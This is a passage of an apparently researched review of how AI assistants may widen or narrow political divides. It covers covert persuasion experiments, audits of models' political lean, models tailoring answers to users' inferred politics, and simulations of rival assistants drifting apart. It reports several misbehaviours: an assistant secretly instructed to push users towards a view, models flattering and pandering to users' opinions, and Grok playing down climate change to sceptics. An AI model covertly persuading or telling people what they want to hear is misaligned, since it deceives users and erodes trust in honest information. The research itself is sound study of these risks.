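An assistant that leaned towards UBI would have argued for it to supporters too, but the experiment included no such conversations, so it can't show whether the assistant's agreement would have pushed supporters further from opponents. The researchers chose a side at random only for people who began with no view either way, including 99 in the covert group. Supporters and opponents of UBI are not the same as Democrats and Republicans, and the main results measure average movement towards the side the assistant argued for, not the distance between the parties.

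The social media test pushed everyone in one direction, as an assistant that takes a side would. But its published results give only the average shift, and the parties are not clearly opposed on the benefits of social media.

The main experiment can be used to estimate how large the effect of a lean might be in ordinary use, if it were as weak there as in the experiment. The upper end of the margin of error for the covert effect was 0.07 SD. If a leaning assistant moved only one party by that much, the gap between the parties would change by the same amount, or about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. The gap would change less if both parties moved in the same direction. This estimate is rough because a lean might produce backlash or affect more divisive issues differently.

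Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on UBI were weak, participants had to hold ten conversations to be paid, and the home page encouraged them to discuss economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study could have led it to underestimate the effect. The researchers kept the assistant restrained to avoid arousing suspicion. They changed only its instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about a month, and they had agreed to join a study in which they might see persuasive information.

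Even a small effect could decide a close election without moving the parties' supporters further apart. But the estimated shift of 1 percentage point in support has a margin of error that includes zero, and it comes from an issue chosen as an easy case for persuasion. Infrequent political use was one of the main limits on persuasion in the experiment, and that limit would weaken if people began to use assistants for politics as often as they did on Election Day.

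### Political writing after ChatGPT's release

AI can also affect public debate through what people write with it. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

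The researchers scored each comment by how much its wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence", for example, counted as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They then measured how comments changed from the three months before ChatGPT's release to the three months after it, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal changes.

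By this measure, liberal-leaning users became more liberal and conservative-leaning users more conservative. The average change would move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less toxic, by enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity. Wang and colleagues attribute the growing division to AI-assisted comments that echoed the posts they answered, which reinforced agreement among like-minded users more than it softened disagreement with opponents.

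The design only weakly supports the claim that ChatGPT caused the division, because the researchers sorted users into liberals and conservatives using comments from June to November 2021, which include the "before" months of the comparison year. Suppose a user's comments usually score −0.10 but averaged −0.15 that autumn. When the user returned to −0.10 that winter, the comparison year would show a move of 0.05 towards the centre. If the same user stayed at −0.10 throughout the following autumn and winter, subtracting the comparison year's change would make it look as though ChatGPT had pushed them 0.05 to the left.

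This problem would be worst among people who post rarely, because a few unusual comments can distort their average. The increase in division was concentrated among these less active users. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater use of AI, since these users' comments showed more signs of it after ChatGPT's release. But the way the researchers sorted users could also produce this pattern.

The signs of AI use are also unreliable. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest chance of human authorship as AI-assisted. They argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but errors that depend on a comment's length or style would not average out.

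The fall in toxicity doesn't depend on sorting users by their politics. However, the 2022 midterm elections were three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and people may have become less hostile once the campaign was over. Wang and colleagues report that, based on several tests, the midterms and site-wide trends are unlikely to explain their results. But toxicity also fell in comments that they classified as written by humans. They suggest that AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more polite, though a cause unrelated to AI could also have reduced toxicity in both kinds of comment.

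Even if ChatGPT caused both changes, the study measured language, not policy opinions or how warmly people feel towards each party. Someone who drafts a reply with ChatGPT may post a comment that is more partisan and more polite than they would have written themselves, without changing their mind about the issue or the other side.

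## Which way deployed assistants lean, and whether they tell everyone the same

Most audits of assistants' politics measure a model's lean by using neutral questions and giving it no information about the user. Newer audits measure accommodation by varying the information the model has about the user or how the user words the question.

### Questionnaires and writing tasks

The simplest way to measure a model's political lean is to give it a political questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six scored left of centre on all three. On 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of questions. On the 293 questions that divided the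 parties most, the share was 75% to 82%.

An answer that counts as closer to the Democrats could be to the left of the average Democrat or between the parties, and these figures don't show which. The difference affects whether the models' lean could widen the gap.

Questionnaires also make a model choose between fixed options, which users rarely do. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study cited in Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

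Writing tasks are closer to ordinary use. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues requested 148,302 Swedish texts from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They paired each of 107 policy proposals with each of 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or an opinion piece, and worded every request in three ways, neutrally, in favour of the proposal and against it. Another model then classified each text on a five-step scale, scored from −2 (only arguments against) to +2 (only arguments for).

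When the request was worded neutrally, the model behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9, and on 50 it mostly gave only arguments for the proposal. When the request named a side, all six models usually argued for that side.

The researchers also compared the models' average scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The scoring also makes these distances hard to interpret. Each party's position was scored as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no neutral option, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study fell in that range. A balanced model would also look closer to parties with milder positions without favouring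 them.

The models also tended to support whatever proposal they were given. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. The wording may partly explain this, since one of the paper's "neutral" requests is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Comparisons between models are more reliable because all received the same requests.

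Bruinsma and colleagues report that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model's apparent position therefore depends partly on which parties it is compared with.

### What readers see in the answers

Researchers can also ask people whether an answer seems slanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents rated nearly all the models as left-leaning, and rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

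Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes research in which Republicans saw more left-wing slant in AI models' answers than Democrats did, though even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. Of those five, readers rated only Gemini close to neutral overall. On whether to abolish the death penalty, they rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as left-leaning and one from Amazon's Nova as right-leaning, so the direction of slant can vary by model and question.

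In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of answers on 20 divisive issues. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party, because many people hold both liberal and conservative views.

They define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally and that no other answer could improve on for one side without pleasing the other less. The second condition rules out answers that both sides dislike equally, such as an unhelpful refusal. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

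| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

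Ordinary answers from four of the five models were more popular with liberals, but they leaned much less than answers the models gave when instructed to advocate a side. The approval gap was 0.12 for GPT's ordinary answers and 0.28 when it took the liberal side. For Claude's ordinary answers it was 0.06, about a fifth of the gap for liberal advocacy. Approval also reflects tone and clarity, so these ratios only roughly measure how far the content leans.

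The lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most models' ordinary answers were more popular with conservatives. An assistant that leans liberal overall may therefore push opinion to the right on some subjects.

### Did Grok move to the right?

Different tests place Grok on different sides of the political centre.

| Period | Method | Result for Grok |
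|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2025 | Readers' ratings, reported by Free Systems | The most left-leaning major model |
| Late 2025 | Political Compass Test | Further right than in earlier tests |
| Late 2025 | Pew's political quiz | Left of centre |
| 2026 | Approval ratings, Stray and colleagues | Almost equal on both sides |
| Summer 2026 | Swedish writing tasks, Bruinsma and colleagues | More conservative than five other models on several issues |

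Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Both late-2025 quiz results are from Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave the same chatbot both quizzes. The chatbot moved right on one but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

However, Grok's answers have also changed. Brookings cites a *New York Times* analysis that compared answers to the same questions from the versions released in May and July 2025. The answers moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. In July, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly criticised its answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. A new version gave a different answer the next day.

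Timoneda compared two releases of Grok using the same scripted conversations about abortion, scoring answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2 under repeated pressure to answer. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same kind of user. Both releases usually declined to take a position, and refusals were counted as 5, so their overall averages of 5.10 and 4.72 don't show most of this change.

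In the Swedish audit, Grok 4.3 was also more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. The evidence therefore supports the view that Grok really did move to the right, although readers' ratings and quizzes already gave conflicting results for Grok in 2025.

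### Do assistants pull people towards the centre?

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* argued that AI assistants might have the opposite effect to social media. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes him distinguishing media that amplify radical voices, such as TikTok and the printing press, from media that favour experts and elites, such as early radio and television. He put chatbots in the second group.

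His analysis found that all the major assistants he tested pulled users away from extreme positions. According to passages quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. Grok would therefore move most people to the right but hardline conservatives towards the centre. The assistants also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections.

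If people respond as the analysis assumes, Republicans who chose a centre-right assistant and Democrats who chose a centre-left one could still move closer together. The groups with moderate rival assistants did so in the earlier two-group example.

Assistants may also avoid the extremes for commercial reasons. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that developers build primarily for businesses, such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers, whereas social media companies profit more directly from holding people's attention. But the argument is stronger for facts than for values, since a law firm's need for accuracy doesn't settle what an assistant should say about abortion.

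Burn-Murdoch measured assistants' answers and did not observe any change in real people's opinions. According to UnHerd (2026), he used language models as simulated users and told half of them what to believe, based on survey data. After each conversation, he calculated the user's new position by giving 80% of the weight to their original view and 20% to the assistant's answer. On a scale from −1 to +1, a user at +0.9 who received an answer at +0.3 would move to

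0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The formula therefore assumes that answers change people's opinions. UnHerd objects that the 20% weight relied on research about chatbots instructed to persuade, not ordinary answers. Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment suggests the objection is serious, because models told only to stay on topic had no detectable effect on opinion.

However, the formula did not guarantee movement towards the centre. If the assistants had fully agreed with each simulated user, no user would have moved, and if their answers had been more extreme than the users' own views, users would have moved outwards. The analysis is therefore some evidence that the answers were more moderate than the views of users at the extremes. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, where assistants may accommodate people more or less than they did the simulated users.

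What counts as extreme also depends on the scale. From Arse to Elbow reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that his survey data emphasised differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left end of its scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. That scale suits studies of the gap between the parties, but it can't show whether assistants moderate people with more radical views.

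*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study with real participants, did not find the same pattern. People talked to one of six models about US politics or AI policy. The spread of their opinions grew after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This result doesn't show that the models polarised people or support the claim that they brought people together.

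### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured accommodation in real accounts. Its 160 participants, from five states with competitive Senate races, asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote. They asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Repeating the questions matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. It made no substantial difference to the sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

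Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. Two AI judges rated it −3, the most pro-Democratic score possible, while an answer to the same person without memory scored 0. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so tailoring the answer to the user removed a pro-Democratic slant in that case.

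These results are preliminary and measure only the effect of memory. With memory off, a model can often still see a user's full name, rough location and information about how they use the service. Whatever the memory setting, an assistant can also adapt its answers to political views that a user reveals during the conversation.

### Scripted users

Differences are much larger in audits with scripted users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six models through developer interfaces or on his own computers. In most conversations, the scripted user revealed a view over several messages, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer.

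On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users, 4.8 with strongly conservative users and 6.8 with users who had revealed nothing. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

Averages can hide these differences. If a model gives liberal users answers that score 9 and conservative users answers that score 1, its average is 5. A model that always gives a balanced answer also averages 5, and so does one that always refuses, if the auditor counts refusals as neutral.

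A model that refuses to answer the final question may still have treated users differently. DeepSeek refused to take a position in about three-quarters of its answers on abortion, but its earlier replies had already begun to side with the user. By the user's fourth statement of their views, those replies averaged 6.9 for strong liberals and 2.9 for strong conservatives.

The models adapted their answers to users' views much less on questions with a settled answer. All of them condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same answer to sceptics as to people who accepted the science. Grok played down the severity of climate change to many sceptics, while Gemma often refused to answer them. As a check, Timoneda also asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every model moved towards the user's opinion. Models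 can therefore readily adapt to users' views, and their restraint on some political subjects seems to come from how developers train and instruct them.

*AI Pandering* found that chatbots accommodated users' political views in longer conversations. The users were AI-controlled and had political personas, but never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with extreme personas.

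### Political labels and loaded words

A single sentence about the user can change a model's answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the user as a conservative Republican, the models were closer to Democrats on only 14–43% of the 500 most partisan survey questions, down from 70–77%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised the share to 85–93%.

The researchers think the usual left lean on questionnaires may come partly from models tailoring their answers to whoever seems to be asking. When they asked models who was likely to be asking the questions, 94% of the responses described a researcher, pollster or academic. And 75% of the time, the models said this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats favoured. Questionnaires may therefore overstate how far assistants lean in ordinary use. But such tailoring can't easily explain why Americans also saw a liberal lean in answers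 to questions taken from Reddit, which don't look like a researcher's questionnaire.

A user's choice of words can reveal their politics and change which side an assistant takes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2% for closed models, which only their developers control.

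Reversals were rarer when models wrote a free answer instead of choosing from a list, falling from 7.3% to 1.2% for closed models. The terms also aren't exact synonyms, so a different answer may partly reflect a difference in meaning. Questions that contained a political assumption had a larger effect on average. For example, one question might stress the pressure immigration puts on public services and another its contribution to economic growth.

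An assistant can therefore give two people different answers without remembering anything about either of them. If Republicans and Democrats word their questions differently, an audit that uses the same neutral wording for everyone will miss this kind of accommodation.

### Why real accounts may show less

The table shows how much answers to left-wing users differed from answers to right-wing users in three of the audits. The Princeton figure assumes that memory shifted answers by the same amount for both parties.

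| Audit | How the model learned the user's politics | Difference between answers | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT | Memory of real conversations | About 0.2 of 6 points | 3% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, two closed models | A short biography | 0.61 to 0.68 of 4 points | 15% to 17% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, open-weight models | A short biography | 0.83 to 1.48 of 4 points | 21% to 37% |
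| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on abortion | Several political messages | 3.6 of 10 points | 36% |
| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on climate change | Several political messages | 0.02 of 10 points | Under 1% |

The scales measure different things, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the scales alone probably don't explain differences this large. Scripted users usually make their politics obvious just before asking a question, whereas a real user's account may contain only an occasional political remark. Many real users are also less partisan than the personas researchers write for them.

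The questions differ too. Timoneda's scripts demand the model's own opinion and press for it twice, while many of the Princeton questions asked for information. The Princeton researchers wrote their questions themselves, so participants' loaded wording could not affect the answers. The ChatGPT product also has instructions that a model accessed through a developer interface may lack. Some of these differences could make the Princeton figure too low for natural conversations, in which people choose their own words and argue back.

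Even large differences between answers don't necessarily widen the gap between users. If strong liberals and strong conservatives stand at 10 and 0 on Timoneda's abortion scale, GPT's answers of 8.4 and 4.8 are both closer to the middle than the users are. By the earlier formula, people who moved towards those answers would move closer together, though less than if everyone heard the same answer. DeepSeek's answers, when it took a position, were 8.2 and 0.1, so they would barely move conservatives towards liberals. The formula doesn't account for agreement possibly making people more extreme, as strongly one-sided flattery did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

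### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's published rules for its models include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", according to Timoneda. OpenAI tests for bias with about 500 prompts, each worded with five different slants. Anthropic gives its models paired requests from opposing sides and checks whether they handle both equally well. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's description of its test explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

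Free Systems objects that both companies use their own models to judge bias, and that AI ratings often differ from those of the public. Many independent audits also use AI judges, so they share part of this weakness. Timoneda and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked a sample of their AI ratings against human ones and found fairly close agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet completed such a check.

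In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. According to Brookings, it limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A model that writes a conservative speech on request can therefore comply.

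The exception fits explicit requests better than it fits accommodation. Someone who asks about "illegal immigrants" has not necessarily asked for a conservative answer, and someone whose account history mentions volunteering for a refugee charity has not asked for a liberal one. The rule also covers deliberate choices by developers, whereas accommodation can emerge from training that rewards answers people like. Brookings criticises the order on different grounds, arguing that its broad definition of ideological bias, which includes concepts such as systemic racism, pushes companies towards conservative views in the name of neutrality.

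Simple instructions can reduce the lean that readers see. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be more neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, apparently because the models used more ambivalent language. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, GPT's two-sided answers reduced the approval gap from 0.12 to 0.01. Approval rose among conservatives and fell only slightly among liberals. These answers came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

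Balanced answers do not satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they didn't accept that there was another side to consider. Free Systems warns that a model can be too even-handed on questions with a clear answer, citing Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets.

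In both experiments, readers judged answers that were not tailored to their politics. The results therefore show that neutrality prompts can reduce a lean, but not whether they would stop an assistant from giving Democrats and Republicans different answers if it had information about their politics.

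## Distrust of a leaning assistant and the sorting of users into rival ones

People who believe an assistant is biased against them can discount its answers or switch to a rival they prefer. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has warned about both reactions. If all assistants lean the same way, the public could divide into people who trust AI and people who don't. If assistants lean different ways, people could choose the ones that reinforce their beliefs.

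### Warning people about bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much influence ChatGPT loses when people hear that it favours the other party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Instructed to be persuasive but truthful, ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of one such belief over three rounds of conversation.

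Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message, and a quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. Half of these people also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Both versions could use real facts, because Altman has given $200,000 towards Joe Biden's re-election and $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

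The table shows how far people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% figure has a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strongest message. The general warning had no detectable effect, so people seem to resist more only when they hear which side the bias favours.

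The transcripts contain little sign that people made less effort or dismissed ChatGPT's arguments. Those who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more than the control group. They were also 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions and trusted chatbots in general 0.10 SD less. A reputation for bias may therefore reduce an assistant's influence in the current conversation and also make people less likely to have future ones with it.

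Even so, ChatGPT kept most of its influence. The effect of the warnings did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. But participants saw only one message before one conversation, and people who hear for years that an assistant is biased may discount it more.

### When only one side distrusts the assistant

In the experiment, both parties heard that ChatGPT opposed them, but an assistant with a left-wing lean would probably lose influence mainly among Republicans. In the earlier two-group example, a shared assistant at −0.2 narrowed the gap from 0.80 to 0.72 when both groups gave it a weight of 0.1. If distrust cut the right's weight by 28%, the gap would narrow only to 0.74, and the public's average opinion would move left by about 0.01 instead of 0.02.

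Distrust could make the assistant widen the gap instead of narrowing it only if the assistant were more extreme than the group on its own side. An assistant at −0.8 widens the gap if the left gives it more than three times as much weight as the right does. If the assistant lost 28% of its influence on the right, the left would give it only 1.4 times as much weight as the right. If half of its right-wing users also abandoned it, that ratio would rise to about 2.8, just short of the threshold.

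These sums cover opinions about policy. Arguing with an assistant that seems to belong to the other side might also make people colder towards that side, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's main results don't include how people felt about the parties after the conversation.

### Choosing between assistants

People who leave an assistant may replace it with one closer to their own politics. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in an experiment, reported in *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and build on its results in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

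In that experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which system to use. Some saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accuracy. With only two systems, a 20-point gap could mean that 60% of one party and 40% of the other chose the same one.

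Paying for accurate answers didn't remove the political difference, perhaps because people sincerely believed the system they liked was also more accurate. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed.

People also tended to keep the system they had. In the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four. Figures from Törnberg and colleagues imply a rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand loyalty may explain part of this, but people could also have had lasting preferences for a system's answers.

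Sorting was stronger in an experiment that made the chatbots' politics more obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that side's ideology. Participants saw examples of the outlets each bot used, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News. When 293 people could choose between the bots, 88.8% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

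In a separate experiment, 412 people had to use both bots, and both changed people's trust in political headlines. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.93 points when a bot correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly called one false. The bot's perceived politics made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user. Trust in those headlines rose less when the bot seemed to be from the other side.

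Because both bots were usually right, people who chose different ones would still mostly have received the same verdicts. But when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points. The right-leaning bot made this mistake, or failed to reach a verdict, somewhat more often. It correctly identified 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning bot 88% to 91%. Sorting does more harm if one side's assistant is less accurate. Neither experiment included questions of value, on which two assistants could disagree without either being wrong.

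Users of X have already sorted themselves by party to some extent. Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed 1.67 million requests on X for a fact-check by Grok or by Perplexity, an AI search engine, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

When Grok and Perplexity checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. Both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. A Republican who prefers Grok therefore still gets unwelcome verdicts, though Grok and Perplexity users sometimes receive opposite answers.

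### When the alternative is a partisan person

People who choose between assistants for political reasons may still prefer any assistant to a person from the other party. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies of this preference. In the first, 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people could earn money by checking political facts. They preferred AI to advisers from the other party by 0.47 SD, and even to advisers from their own party by 0.23 SD, although they thought all sources were equally competent.

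In the third study, 277 people sorted shapes, a task unrelated to politics. They still preferred AI to advisers from the other group, by 0.19 SD, but no longer preferred it to advisers from their own. The paper attributes AI's appeal to its apparent neutrality.

If that explanation is right, an assistant could reach people who would refuse to listen to a human opponent, which would help a shared assistant narrow the gap between the parties. But it could lose this advantage once it gained a political reputation. Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

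### How sorted users could drive assistants apart

Developers train assistants partly on feedback. For example, they collect judgements of which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If Democrats and Republicans use different assistants, each company may receive feedback mostly from one party. Törnberg and colleagues describe how this could become self-reinforcing, in what they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral":

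1. People choose assistants partly for political reasons.
2. Each assistant learns from its own users' feedback, which moves its answers towards their politics.
3. People respond to the growing difference by sorting themselves further, which makes the next round of feedback more one-sided.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second step on three open-weight models. They trained one copy of each on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another on feedback from the reverse mix. Each simulated user preferred whichever available answer was most popular with their party in Pew surveys. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

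The two copies of Alibaba's Qwen gave different answers to 41% of these questions, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all 15 training runs, the copy with the mainly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Some of the individual differences may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on the same audience. Qwen's copies also diverged in subject areas left out of the training, but copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

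These percentages show how much effect feedback can have under strong pressure, and are probably too high for today's assistants. The choices in the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues would produce a far less one-sided audience than 90/10. The result also depends on how intensively the models are trained. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

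Companies can weaken the second step by pooling feedback, so that a model learns from the whole population instead of its own audience. The table shows the effect in a smaller version of Qwen.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is clear. In practice, a company whose users mostly share one party's politics couldn't pool enough feedback alone. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that rival companies could use common reference data or accept independent audits, though they expect companies to resist sharing data that gives them an advantage. Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences the shared data should represent.

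### When the simulated assistants diverge

To study all three steps together, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users' opinions cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, and the assistants start close to 0. In each round, users choose an assistant and are more likely to pick one near their own position. Each assistant then moves from its current position z to

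z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users, η is how strongly it responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back towards the centre.

In a simplified version with two assistants, a small difference can grow. Suppose the assistants start at −0.05 and +0.05, and every user is at either −0.4 or +0.4. With the researchers' main settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), a right-wing user picks the right-hand assistant 60% of the time. That assistant's audience then averages about +0.08, which is further right than the assistant, so the assistant moves slightly right, to +0.051. In the next round it attracts a slightly more right-wing audience. The two assistants eventually settle at about −0.26 and +0.26.

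Whether small differences grow depends on α, which measures how strongly political distance affects people's choices. In the two-assistant version, they grow if

α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.4

With the main settings, the threshold is 3. Below it, the assistants drift back to the centre. If developers pull harder towards the centre (λ = 0.05), the threshold rises to 5.

Törnberg and colleagues set α to 4 in their main simulation. They also estimated α from the choices people made in the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, but the estimate depends on how far apart people thought the systems were. A 20-point gap in choices implies that people care a great deal about politics if the systems seemed nearly identical, and less if they seemed far apart. The four estimates are about 1, 2, 2 and 4, so only the highest would start the spiral in the two-assistant version. Plausible values also fall on both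 sides of the transition in the full simulation.

The full simulation confirms that the spiral requires each assistant to learn from its own audience. When the researchers randomly reassigned feedback among the assistants, most of the divergence disappeared. The assistants diverged more when users tended to return to the one they had used before.

The simulation shows assistants moving apart but keeps users' opinions fixed. If those opinions changed, the gap between users might still narrow. In the two-assistant version, the assistants settle at ±0.26 while the users are at ±0.4, so each assistant is more moderate than most of its users. If users moved a tenth of the way towards the assistants they chose, the gap would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 by the earlier formula for rival assistants. A shared assistant would reduce it to 0.72.

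An assistant that learned from its average user could leave the public no more divided than it already was, but less united than a shared assistant would. Division would be worse if the most partisan users supplied most of the feedback, because their assistant could then become more extreme than its typical user. One-sided agreement might also harden opinions, as it did in experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

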